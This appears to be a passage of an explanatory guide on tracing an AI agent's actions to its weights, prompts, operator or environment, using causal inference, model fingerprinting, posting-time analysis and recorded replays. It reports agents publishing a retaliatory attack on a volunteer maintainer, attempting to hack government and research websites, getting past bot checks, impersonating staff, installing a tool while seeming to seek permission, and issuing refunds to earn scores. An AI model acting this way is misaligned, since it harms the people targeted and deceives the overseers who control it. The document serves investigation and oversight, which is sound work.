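# How to tell whether an AI agent's behavior came from its weights, its instructions, its operator or its environment

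## What it means to attribute an agent's behavior to a cause

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it can search the web, run programs, send messages and publish text as well as answer questions. Attribution means finding out which part of this system produced a particular action. It matters because different parts need different fixes. A developer (the organization that trained the model) can retrain it, while an operator (whoever deploys the agent and sets its prompt, tools and permissions) can quickly rewrite an instruction. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, argue that finding the source should come before choosing the remedy. They worry that a guardrail can make an agent's output comply with a rule while leaving the underlying distortion in the model.

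In an invented case, an agent with an unknown owner submits a record to a volunteer-run database of bird sightings, and a volunteer reviewer rejects it. Five hours later, a long article appears on the agent's blog, naming the volunteer and accusing her of faking her own records. The article has at least nine possible causes.

| Candidate cause | What it is | How it could have led to the article |
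|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers that make up the model | Training left the model prone to retaliate after a rejection |
| System prompt | Standing text ahead of the conversation that gives the model its role and rules | The prompt describes a combative character |
| Owner's instructions | Standing orders from the person the agent works for | The owner told the agent to answer every critic in public |
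| Memory and earlier turns | Notes and past messages that carry over into the current step | A saved note records that an earlier angry post drew many readers |
| Scaffold and tools | The code around the model that runs its loop, calls tools and manages memory | The agent can publish without anyone's approval |
| Environment | Everything the agent acts on or reads, other than its instructions and other agents | A forum page that the agent read already accused the volunteer |
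| Peer agents | Other AI agents whose messages or leftover files reach this one | Another agent suggested exposing the volunteer |
| A human acting through the agent | A person who dictates the action or uses the agent's accounts | The owner wrote the article and posted it under the agent's name |
| Chance in sampling | The random element in how a model produces text | The same setup would usually have produced a polite reply |

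An agent's output alone rarely shows which of these caused it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives three examples of odd behavior with different causes. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to criticize China's ruling party, but by CSET's account the refusals disappeared when people ran the weights alone, which suggests that the system around the model caused them. The chatbot Grok kept bringing up conspiracy theories about South Africa because someone had sabotaged its system prompt. In April 2026, GPT models developed a fixation on goblins, which CSET traces to two training processes whose effects compounded.

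### How an agent produces an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the system message, the definitions of the available tools, the standing instructions, a note about the local environment and the user's request. The model then produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If that text requests a tool, such as a command that lists files, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool request. Because the prompt keeps growing, the scaffold eventually replaces it with a shorter version (compaction).

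Everything in the prompt at a given moment makes up the context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. Each pass through the loop is then a random draw:

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid c_t;\ \theta, \tau)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $c_t$ is the context, $\theta$ is the weights and $\tau$ is the sampling settings, which control how far the software departs from always taking the most likely token. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same expression and writes the context out as a history, $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. The first, $o_0$, is the system prompt or user request, the later $o$'s are tool results, retrieved documents and memories, and the $a$'s are the agent's earlier steps, including its reasoning. After each action the scaffold builds the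 next context, usually by appending to the current one and sometimes by compacting it.

The system prompt, the owner's instructions, memory, the environment and peer agents all reach the model as tokens in the context $c_t$. The scaffold selects those tokens and also determines what an action can do in the world. The weights stay constant through the run and determine how the model responds to whatever the context holds. A human can intervene by typing into the context or by posting to the blog directly. In the second case, the formula does not apply to the article.

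Instructions and surroundings can compete because they arrive in one stream. According to Bolin, Codex labels items in the prompt as system, developer, user or assistant, in descending priority, but these labels don't physically prevent the agent from doing anything. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had a general instruction to be resourceful before asking and a specific one to stand down on installing a certain tool. After someone forwarded it routine content, with no attack involved, the agent went ahead with the installation while signaling that it was seeking permission. The paper's interpretation is that the forwarded content made the general instruction more salient. This is plausible, but it is based on a single incident and doesn't settle whether the instructions or the environment caused the behavior.

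Something can be in an agent's context without causing its behavior. In one example from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs with labeled causes, a tool result contains a planted instruction, but the agent carries on with the user's task. The benchmark attributes the action to the user's request and treats the planted text as a distractor. A behavior can also need explaining even when it doesn't look like a malfunction. Qian and colleagues describe a customer service agent that receives a question about a late parcel and issues a refund. The run contains no errors, and the agent issued the refund because of a memory that past refunds had earned high scores.

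The draw matters because a behavior that looks like a freak event to its victim can be close to certain across a deployment. Suppose the bird-database agent has a 2% chance of publishing an attack each time it receives a rejection. Over 200 independent rejections, the chance of at least one attack is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%.

### The event, the rate and the blame

People who ask why an agent produced an article may want to know what caused that particular article, what makes such articles more common, or who is to blame. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

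Statisticians distinguish the effects of causes, which concern rates, from the causes of effects, which concern single events. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the difference with a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show general causation (the drug can cause diabetes) and then specific causation (it caused these particular women's diabetes). The court found that they had not established general causation at doses up to 40 mg, allowed that it could be considered at 80 mg, and found specific causation unproven in both of the cases selected for close examination. Dawid and Musio point out that in the specific question we already know that the woman took the drug and that she has diabetes, and are unsure only whether one caused the other. *The Probability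 of Causation* (2017) concludes that the evidence expert witnesses give about groups bears on an individual case indirectly at best.

*Probability of Root Cause* (2026) explains that a cause can raise the average rate of an outcome without affecting every individual. Some individuals would have the outcome with or without the cause, and some would never have it. Blaming the cause is a mistake for either group. The same is true of an agent's runs. A combative prompt may triple the rate of attacks, but a given attack may be one that would also have happened under a mild prompt.

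How much can rates say about the single case? Let $p_1$ be the attack rate with the combative prompt and $p_0$ the rate without it, both from a clean experiment. Let $PC$ be the probability that an attack which occurred with the prompt would have been absent without it. The two rates confine $PC$ only to an interval:

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right) \ \le\ PC\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

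If the attack rate is 6% with the prompt and 2% without it, $PC$ lies between 67% and 100%, so the prompt must have caused at least four of every six attacks. The other two might have happened anyway, or the prompt might have caused them too while preventing attacks in other runs. We can't tell which from the rates alone. If the rates are 6% and 5%, $PC$ lies between 17% and 100%. Dawid and Musio show that observing further variables can narrow such intervals but in general can't reduce them to a single value.

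An investigator can run a recorded context through the same model repeatedly, whereas a doctor cannot have a patient relive her three years on the drug. Each run samples a new response, so the result is still a rate, but one measured in circumstances almost identical to those of the event.

Blame is separate from causation, and its standards come from law and the duties of organizations. An owner who never mentioned the volunteer may be at fault for leaving the agent unattended, and a sentence in a prompt can cause harm that its writer could not have foreseen.

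### Cause as what an intervention would change

The useful definition of cause here is the interventionist one, in which $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if changing $X$ while holding everything else fixed would change $Y$ or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces the modern versions to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Both distinguish setting a variable from observing it. Barometer readings correlate with storms because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle would not prevent a storm. Combative prompts could correlate with attacks in the same way, if the owners who write such prompts also encourage their agents to attack.

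Woodward's version puts four conditions on a proper intervention. Suppose the investigator replaces the agent's persona file, an editable part of the prompt that describes its character and aims. First, the investigator alone must determine what the file contains. This condition fails if the agent rewrites the file halfway through the run. Second, the replacement must affect the outcome only through the character and aims the file describes. If the old file also held the blog's password, the article will disappear for reasons unrelated to character. Third, the timing of the change must not depend on something else that affects the outcome. This condition fails if the owner softened the file in the same week that he started reading drafts. Fourth, the other causes, including the web pages that the agent reads, must stay the same.

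The size of an effect is then a difference between two settings $x$ and $x'$ in stated background circumstances $B$:

$$E[Y \mid do(x), B] - E[Y \mid do(x'), B]$$

The $B$ is easy to overlook. A persona file may have a large effect with one model and none with another, so "the persona file caused it" is incomplete unless we name the model and the file used for comparison. "The weights caused it" is also incomplete on its own. Every action depends on both weights and context, so the claim is meaningful only as a comparison, for example with a different model in the same context.

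Zhang and colleagues propose suspecting the model when a pattern of behavior persists across prompts, roles and constraints, and suspecting the context when the pattern shifts with them. This is a sensible first screen, but they offer it as a perspective, without experimental support, and it can mislead in both directions. A pattern may persist because every prompt in the test ran inside the same scaffold. A pattern that shifts with the prompt may still be peculiar to one set of weights, if the same change of wording does not affect other models.

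Under this definition, omissions count as causes. A gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, and in the same sense the absence of an approval step can cause the article. The definition also means that removing a real cause may not change the outcome if there is a backup, such as a second gunman who would have fired if the first had not. Philosophers handle this by holding the backup fixed at what it actually did (the second gunman doesn't fire) and then varying the first cause. This is one of several reasons why causes that work together need their own experimental designs.

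### What "goal-directed" can mean

People would naturally say that the agent was trying to punish the volunteer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a way to say this without assuming an inner wish. The better we can predict an agent's behavior by assuming it is optimizing for an outcome, the more goal-directed the behavior is toward that outcome. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores high, while one that wanders at random gets the lowest score.

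Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. One of their objections is that the same actions may fit broader or narrower goals, such as "wants cheese," "wants this cheese" and "wants to stop being hungry," just as the article may fit a goal of punishing the volunteer, getting the record accepted or drawing readers. Another is that the calculation becomes intractable once a second agent is present and each one's best move depends on the other's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that observers can infer what a dog believes because they already know roughly what dogs want, whereas a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain.

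An agent may also fail to reach an outcome because it is unable to, not because it is indifferent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to control for ability in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by changing the agent's surroundings while keeping the task equally hard. They had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grid mazes to a goal square, then reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes and swapped start with goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to performance. But when they left a useless key in the maze, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. So even in a simple environment, an agent can pursue an outcome consistently under one kind of change and stray from it under another.

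For an investigator, it is enough to say that an agent has a goal if, within a run, its actions keep heading for the same outcome when its surroundings change. Suppose an agent posted an accusation on a blog. If the blog is unavailable in a copy of the run and the agent posts the accusation on a forum instead, that would be good evidence of goal-directed behavior in those circumstances. It would not show that the model pursues the same goal in its other conversations, each of which starts from a different context.

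### Why open deployments are harder

In a laboratory, the investigator picks the model, writes the prompt, builds the environment and keeps the trace, which is the record of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. Outside the laboratory, any of these may be missing. The bird-database case has a real counterpart from February 2026, which Willison (2026) reported on his blog as it unfolded. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an agent that went by MJ Rathbun. An attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* set out what could and could not be known.

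The operator reported switching among several models from several providers, so there was no single model to examine and no one company could see everything the agent did. The instructions could change too. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes as a collection of system prompts in seven text files, a connector to outside services and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule. Shambaugh noted before the operator came forward that both the human and the agent can edit one of those files, the persona file. The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file or changed. The file was therefore partly a cause of the agent's behavior and partly a result of it.

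Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Other agents may have played a part, since the operator said this one had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Rerunning the agent today with live web access would risk exposing it to news coverage of its own attack.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session. He favors the first explanation because the agent was active for 59 hours continuously and published long posts too quickly for someone to have produced them by hand. These are one careful person's estimates, but he was also the target of the attack, and much of the other evidence comes from an anonymous operator with a motive to play down their own role.

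*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that better detectors will not remove a limit outsiders face: any post that an agent could have written unprompted could also have come from a private instruction they cannot see. The paper, which studies 370,737 Moltbook posts from 46,872 agents, allows one partial exception: an agent that reacts to a fresh event faster than a person could type an order was probably acting alone, though a slow reaction proves nothing. The argument shows that both explanations fit the public evidence, not that they are equally likely, so odds like Shambaugh's can still be reasonable. It also assumes that the observer cannot see the agent's configuration, and the paper accepts that a platform could resolve part of the question by disclosing its agents' system prompts.

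## Finding out which model and which human are behind an agent

Before testing how a prompt or web page affected an agent, an investigator needs to know whether the activity came from software, which model produced it, who was running that model, and whether a person ordered the specific action. Outsiders usually have to work this out from public traces, and a trace that answers one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

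### Recognizing that an agent was at work

Researchers first looked for AI agents by setting traps. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov ran a decoy server for about three months. They planted text that a language model might obey but an ordinary attack script would ignore, and they timed the visitors' responses. They logged 8,130,731 hacking attempts and found eight potential AI agents.

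By 2026, agents were leaving enough traffic in public records that researchers could study them without setting a trap. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, examined the records of urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses for security threats. An agent that can't reach a site itself can have the scanner open it instead. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released tens of thousands of queries that they believe came from agents. In one case from March 6, 2026, the visitor wanted Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a plain request failed, it tried a tool that extracts the text of web pages. When that also failed, it put a small program inside a web address. Thousands of requests used the same technique from mid-April onward, and these are much less likely to have come from a person than the March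 requests, which one persistent programmer could have made.

Cable and colleagues are less sure about some bursts of queries from November 2025 for theme park statistics and Thai government data. These were simpler lookups, and they resemble the later activity mainly in the information requested.

An agent's requests sometimes reveal its exact task. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined traffic that passed through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's civil rights data site. More than 10,000 carried a tag starting with "oai." Of those, 99.6% combined codes for the 2017–18 school year, victims of race-based bullying and particular states. These codes match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark of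 web research, which asks which of four southern states had the most school counselors relative to such victims.

Sending 200,000 requests to answer one question is strong evidence of automation, since nobody would do that by hand. The agents had apparently been instructed to do an ordinary lookup task when they made a crude, failed attempt to break into the site. But anyone can download DeepSearchQA, so a match with its questions doesn't identify the model or the company.

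### Naming the company

The letters "oai" suggest OpenAI, but a sender can put any tag in a request. OpenAI's own disclosure is firmer evidence. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on September 25 that the company had disclosed that its models may have targeted government websites, including the Education Department's.

The evidence linking the urlquery.net traffic to OpenAI came from an obscure German-language wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on September 4, documents about 18,000 posts there by agents that described themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the 30 days before June 21, when internet addresses related to OpenAI first visited it. They stopped on June 22. Gizmodo treated the visits as a hint of a connection. The visits alone would show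 only that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki, but the fact that the agents stopped a day later suggests that the company could switch them off. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

Cable and colleagues linked two hacking attempts, against the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the wiki swarm because the targets, tactics and timing matched. Thousands of similar requests on urlquery.net fell sharply on the same day as the wiki edits. They did not link a third attempt, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, to the swarm. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The announcement probably covers the same Australian incident, in which case the outside researchers' inference was right.

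Tactics now look like the weakest of the three kinds of match. In October 2026 a different group of investigators found agents on Chinese infrastructure that also packed programs into addresses and had urlquery.net run them. Agents from different companies face the same obstacles and may well arrive at the same workaround. Cable and colleagues were therefore sensible not to confidently attribute a Canadian case to OpenAI, even though the tactics were consistent with activity they had already attributed to the company. In that case they found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which carried attacks, made in a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

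Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists three October posts by volunteers, only one of which names the models involved. In that post, MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during public benchmark runs. People who run a benchmark normally record which model they are testing, which is probably why the volunteers could name these. The other two posts end with "Model and operator unknown." In one, agents analyzed a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, in one instance splitting the code across 42 web addresses. In the other, agents searched five historical newspaper archives.

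Such cases stall because the target site receives the scanner's internet address rather than the agent's, the scanner's public record includes the requested page but not the agent's prompt or reasoning, and several companies may be running the same benchmark.

The organization running an agent may also have had no part in training it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. The events happened during a third-party alignment evaluation, and Epoch AI names Trajectory Labs as the organization involved. An investigator who identified only the model's developer would not have known who was running the agents.

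### Asking the agents

*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,600 attempts between September 28 and October 8 to extract data from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. The investigators tried questioning the agents while they were still active, and traced their code to a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) on Tencent's cloud. Cloud companies rent machines to many customers, so this alone would show where the agents ran but not who ran them. The sandbox was also consistent with the infrastructure of Hunyuan, Tencent's own AI effort, which narrows down the possible operators but doesn't prove who it was.

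Eicher and colleagues reached the agents by advertising a data-fetching service on their own website, in text that human readers couldn't see. When agents wrote in with requests, the investigators asked them questions. They asked one agent which model it was, and about seven minutes later it replied that it was an automated research agent checking a public fact about a map. After another question, it said that it ran in a restricted Tencent sandbox and declined to give more detail for security reasons. Some agents in the fleet identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, but the investigators think this was probably a mistake.

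These answers are weak evidence. A language model can pick up another model's name from its training text. The agents were also aware of the investigators' preliminary report by then, so an answer that agreed with the report could have come from it.

### Testing which model is answering

A model's answers to other questions are a better guide to its identity than the name it gives when asked what it is. An investigator who can prompt an unknown interface can send it a fixed set of prompts many times, do the same with a candidate model, and compare the two distributions of answers. For example, when asked 100 times to name a bird, one model may output "robin" 60 times and another 40 times.

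A standard statistic for the comparison is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(Y,Y')] + E[k(Z,Z')] - 2\,E[k(Y,Z)]$$

Here $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent answers from the unknown interface to the same prompt, $Z$ and $Z'$ are two from the candidate, and $k$ scores how similar two answers are. The statistic is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. If $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to $\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$, where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities that the interface and the candidate give answer $a$. Long answers almost never match exactly, so for them $k$ has to score partial matches, for example by the share of positions at which two texts have the same character. The investigator then averages the statistic over the prompts.

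To check whether chance could explain the result, the investigator shuffles the source labels among the answers to each prompt and recalculates the statistic, repeating this a few thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

The number of queries depends on how different the models are. For a single answer with probabilities $p$ and $q$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% threshold takes roughly this many answers from each source:

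$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

If one model answers "robin" 60% of the time and the other 40%, telling them apart takes about 94 answers from each. If the rates are 60% and 50%, it takes about 384. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, so distinguishing two similar versions of one model can take a great many queries. Using many different prompts avoids relying on one that both models happen to answer alike.

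The test can rule out a candidate model, but it can't prove a match. If it shows no difference, the investigator may have sent too few queries, or an untested model may give the same answers.

A persona can cause the opposite error, making the test reject the right candidate. The investigator samples the combined effect of the weights, the system prompt and the sampling settings, so a model told to talk like a pirate will answer differently from the plain model. Running the candidate with the same persona prompt would fix this, but an outsider rarely has it. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on extra examples, changes the weights themselves. The test then correctly detects a difference, but the result misleads anyone who wants to know which base model the operator started from. Fine-tuning a model on a second model's answers can even make it look like the second model.

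Investigators face two more obstacles with agents on the open internet. They need samples from the candidate model, which they can't get if it is an unreleased model that a company runs internally. They also need a way to prompt the agent, and a channel like the hidden text in the Amap case yields a few replies, not hundreds.

### Who was behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, would have been a poor subject for such a test because it had a custom persona and its operator kept switching models. Shambaugh's public investigation focused on the human behind the agent instead.

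An agent was almost certainly involved. Willison noticed that the GitHub account's profile had a string of crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw, the software the agent ran on. After Shambaugh asked for forensic help, a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to chart the account's activity. Shambaugh found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and that the attack came eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any time. Shambaugh also plotted activity by hour of the day, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone. He gave up on this because the agent was often responding to other people, and he thought the plot mostly showed when American users were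 active.

Writing style helped distinguish the agent from its operator. The agent's posts had the bold type, headers and em dashes common in AI text, while the operator's later statement rambled and had spelling errors. Shambaugh also noticed that the operator used curly apostrophes and the agent straight ones, which suggests that the operator drafted the statement in a word processor. So a model very probably worded the attack, but it could have done so on the operator's orders.

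Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to own the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. The operator later showed that they could publish on the agent's blog. This proves that they controlled the blog at that time, but not that their description of the earlier events is true.

The operator described a social experiment in which they had set up the agent on an isolated virtual machine to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. Their messages to it were brief, such as "you respond, dont ask me," and they said they had not read the attack before it went up. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally. The operator wrote that they had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile, and then "I did tell it what to say or how to respond." They presumably meant "did not tell,"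 but the sentence as written is an admission that they directed the agent's response.

They also published the agent's persona file. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, push back, and not let people or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The "only real rule" is not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

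Shambaugh considers two versions of the theory that the agent acted alone. In one, the operator wrote the combative lines and then paid little attention. In the other, the agent became combative by editing its own file. He notes that OpenClaw's default file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest a human writer, while other lines read like AI text. His best guess is that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added to them.

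There is also a reasonable case that the operator directed the attack. They waited six days to come forward, stayed anonymous and offered only a partial apology. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within about two hours of the story going viral, which gives someone a motive, although Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists. But the agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling.

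Shambaugh wanted the persona file's edit history, but nobody has produced it. The operator did not say which model wrote the attack. The agent posted its own copy of the persona file, which matches the operator's apart from several missing lines at the end. But the operator controlled the blog where the agent posted it, so the two copies are not independent. Even if the file is authentic, finding out how much it contributed to the attack would require experiments that run the agent with and without it.

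### Separating people from agents on Moltbook

Shambaugh acknowledged a small chance that a human had posed as an agent or prompted the text by hand. In support, he cited a Tsinghua University study for the estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, though the study doesn't quite show that.

There were good reasons to suspect human involvement on Moltbook. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a security lapse exposed the platform's database. About 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and people could post directly as any of those agents. Researchers who use Moltbook data often can't rule out human involvement. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis did not check whether every account was non-human, though one account's 6,384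 posts in 15 days suggest automation.

Li's method relies on OpenClaw's timer. An agent wakes every four hours or more, reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes back to sleep. A person who tells it to post immediately breaks the rhythm. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

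Li scored accounts on how irregularly they posted, and counted those below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The 54.8% is therefore a share of the more active accounts, not of all activity. It also reflects only irregular timing, which doesn't establish that humans were posing as agents.

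An agent's timing can also be irregular without human involvement. If an agent wakes exactly on schedule and posts with probability $s$ each time, its CoV is $\sqrt{1-s}$. An agent that posts at half of its wakings scores 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group. To count as autonomous, an agent has to post at more than three quarters of its wakings. An outage can raise the score further. An agent that makes ten posts four hours apart, except for one 44-hour gap, scores about 1.5 and is classed as human-influenced. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours during the study, so the result depends on excluding that gap.

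Li checked whether other signals supported the timing score, but neither promotional wording nor the profiles of the agents' owners was significantly associated with it. Li interprets this as a sign that the signals capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, but we would also expect this result if the timing score were mostly noise.

The validation therefore depends on the shutdown, after which every agent needed its owner to log it in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, and concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But the paper also reports that 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous in the first days after the restart, and attributes this to timer-driven agents returning before human-operated ones, which contradicts the first explanation. The 47.9% also comes from a three-day window, and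 Li found that accounts look more regular over shorter periods.

Li then traced six viral themes, including a crustacean religion and anti-human manifestos, to the first accounts that posted them. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous. The timing of the first account to post the manifestos was ambiguous, so Li relied on the fall in their share of posts, from 0.43% before the shutdown to 0.06% afterward. But that share would have fallen anyway if the manifestos were a fad that had ended. A score for an account's whole fortnight also can't show who wrote a single post.

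Timing works better for linking accounts to each other. Four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in part of Li's data, nearly all on February 5. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. It's hard to see how independent agents could have done this. Li first attributes the accounts to a single human controller, but concedes that their unusually varied comments point away from one operator. There is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but it doesn't establish how many people were behind them.

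Posting times can indicate where some owners live. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) shows a modest rise in posts between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, probably because many owners start their agents then. But an owner who starts an agent hasn't necessarily told it what to write. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may also be writing about a subject its owner chose, because an owner can write "promote my coin" into a persona file once and the agent will do so on schedule for weeks.

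## Recording a run and replaying it with one thing changed

Counterfactual replay means restarting a recorded run from a chosen step (the branch point) with one thing changed. To find out how much a persona file contributed to an attack, an investigator needs a record complete enough to restart the agent this way. Shambaugh had no such record of MJ Rathbun's run. With one, he could have deleted a line such as "Don't stand down" from the persona file, restarted the agent repeatedly from just before it wrote the attack, and counted how often the attack still happened.

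### What to save

A replay has to give the model the same context it had at the branch point, then handle its actions as the original system would have.

| What to save | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A provider can change the model behind an unchanged name |
| Sampling settings | The settings that reached the provider may differ from the ones the operator requested |
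| Full prompt for every model call, including tool definitions | The chat window may show only part of what the model received |
| Persona and memory files, with their edit history | The owner or the agent may change them during the run |
| Tool calls and their results | Web pages and databases change after the event |
| Compaction summaries and the text they replaced | After compaction, the model works from the summary alone |
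| Reasoning text | Earlier reasoning can be part of the context for later steps |
| Scaffold code and its rules for retrying and stopping | Another version may build a different prompt or stop at a different point |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds the state of the environment to this list and recommends resetting it between attempts. Otherwise, an agent that deletes a file in the first replay would start the second without it. With a team of agents, the order of events matters too. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires a record of every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision to replay a team's run faithfully. The replay software must also check that each new request matches the recorded one before returning the stored answer.

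*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses between paths in its code. Replaying a saved output is faithful only if that output depended on the saved input alone, which isn't true of a tool that also reads a clock or a database. In the paper's small test agents, saving a call took 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes, though agents with long prompts would need more space. Privacy is a stronger reason not to record than time or storage, since the logs copy any secrets and personal data that pass through the agent. Chronicle removes these before it stores anything.

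The recorder should also write to a place agents can't edit. The 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face involved falsified logs, and a replay from a false record would reconstruct a run that never happened.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

The software draws each token at random, so two runs from the same context can differ. Setting the temperature, a sampling setting, to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token.

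Hosted models' outputs still vary at temperature zero. According to the AI company Thinking Machines, as reported by Willison (2025), this happens because the load on the server changes how many requests it processes together in a batch. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the size of the batch affects the order. If two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text follows from that choice.

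Fixing the seed, the number that starts a random generator, doesn't guarantee identical runs on a hosted service. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact replays from a local model that had a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. For hosted models, some of which no longer accept a temperature setting, it instead reports how often the replayed action matches the recorded one.

Tools also add variation, because a search made today may return different pages from the same search last month. Reusing recorded responses removes this variation. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a program that sits between an agent and the outside services it uses, including the model provider. It saves every request and response while recording, then blocks the internet during a replay and answers each request from the saved file. All 250 test replays, across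 five kinds of task, reproduced the original run.

That perfect score shows only that the recorder works, not that the model would do the same thing again, because the saved file includes the model's own responses. To learn how a change would have affected the agent, the investigator has to replay the record up to the branch point and run the model live from there.

Chawla and Koul show why the changed part must run live. In one of their six test incidents, a trading agent receives a request for about $1,000 of stock, reads the amount as a number of shares, and sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. They replayed the model's recorded decision but ran the trading tool live with new code, and the test correctly distinguished the faulty tool from the repaired one. When they served every response from the record, the tool never ran, so both versions failed alike. The incidents used a fixed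 stand-in for the model, so the tests don't show how a real model would respond to a change.

A replay can also do damage if it runs real tools. The paper on a recorder named *NovaFabric* (September 2026) reports that its replay mode used stored responses in place of the model but still ran the tools. When the developers replayed a run that included a remote login, the software tried to connect to the real machine. A later paper on NovaFabric (2026) describes a mode that also uses stored results for tools connected through MCP, a common standard. Anyone replaying a harmful run should disconnect it from the network first and not rely on the replay software to do so.

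### The procedure

Suppose that shortly before writing its own article, the bird-database agent read a forum page accusing the volunteer. An investigator with a full record could test the page's influence as follows.

1. State a hypothesis that could turn out false, such as "the accusation on the forum page made the agent more likely to publish one."
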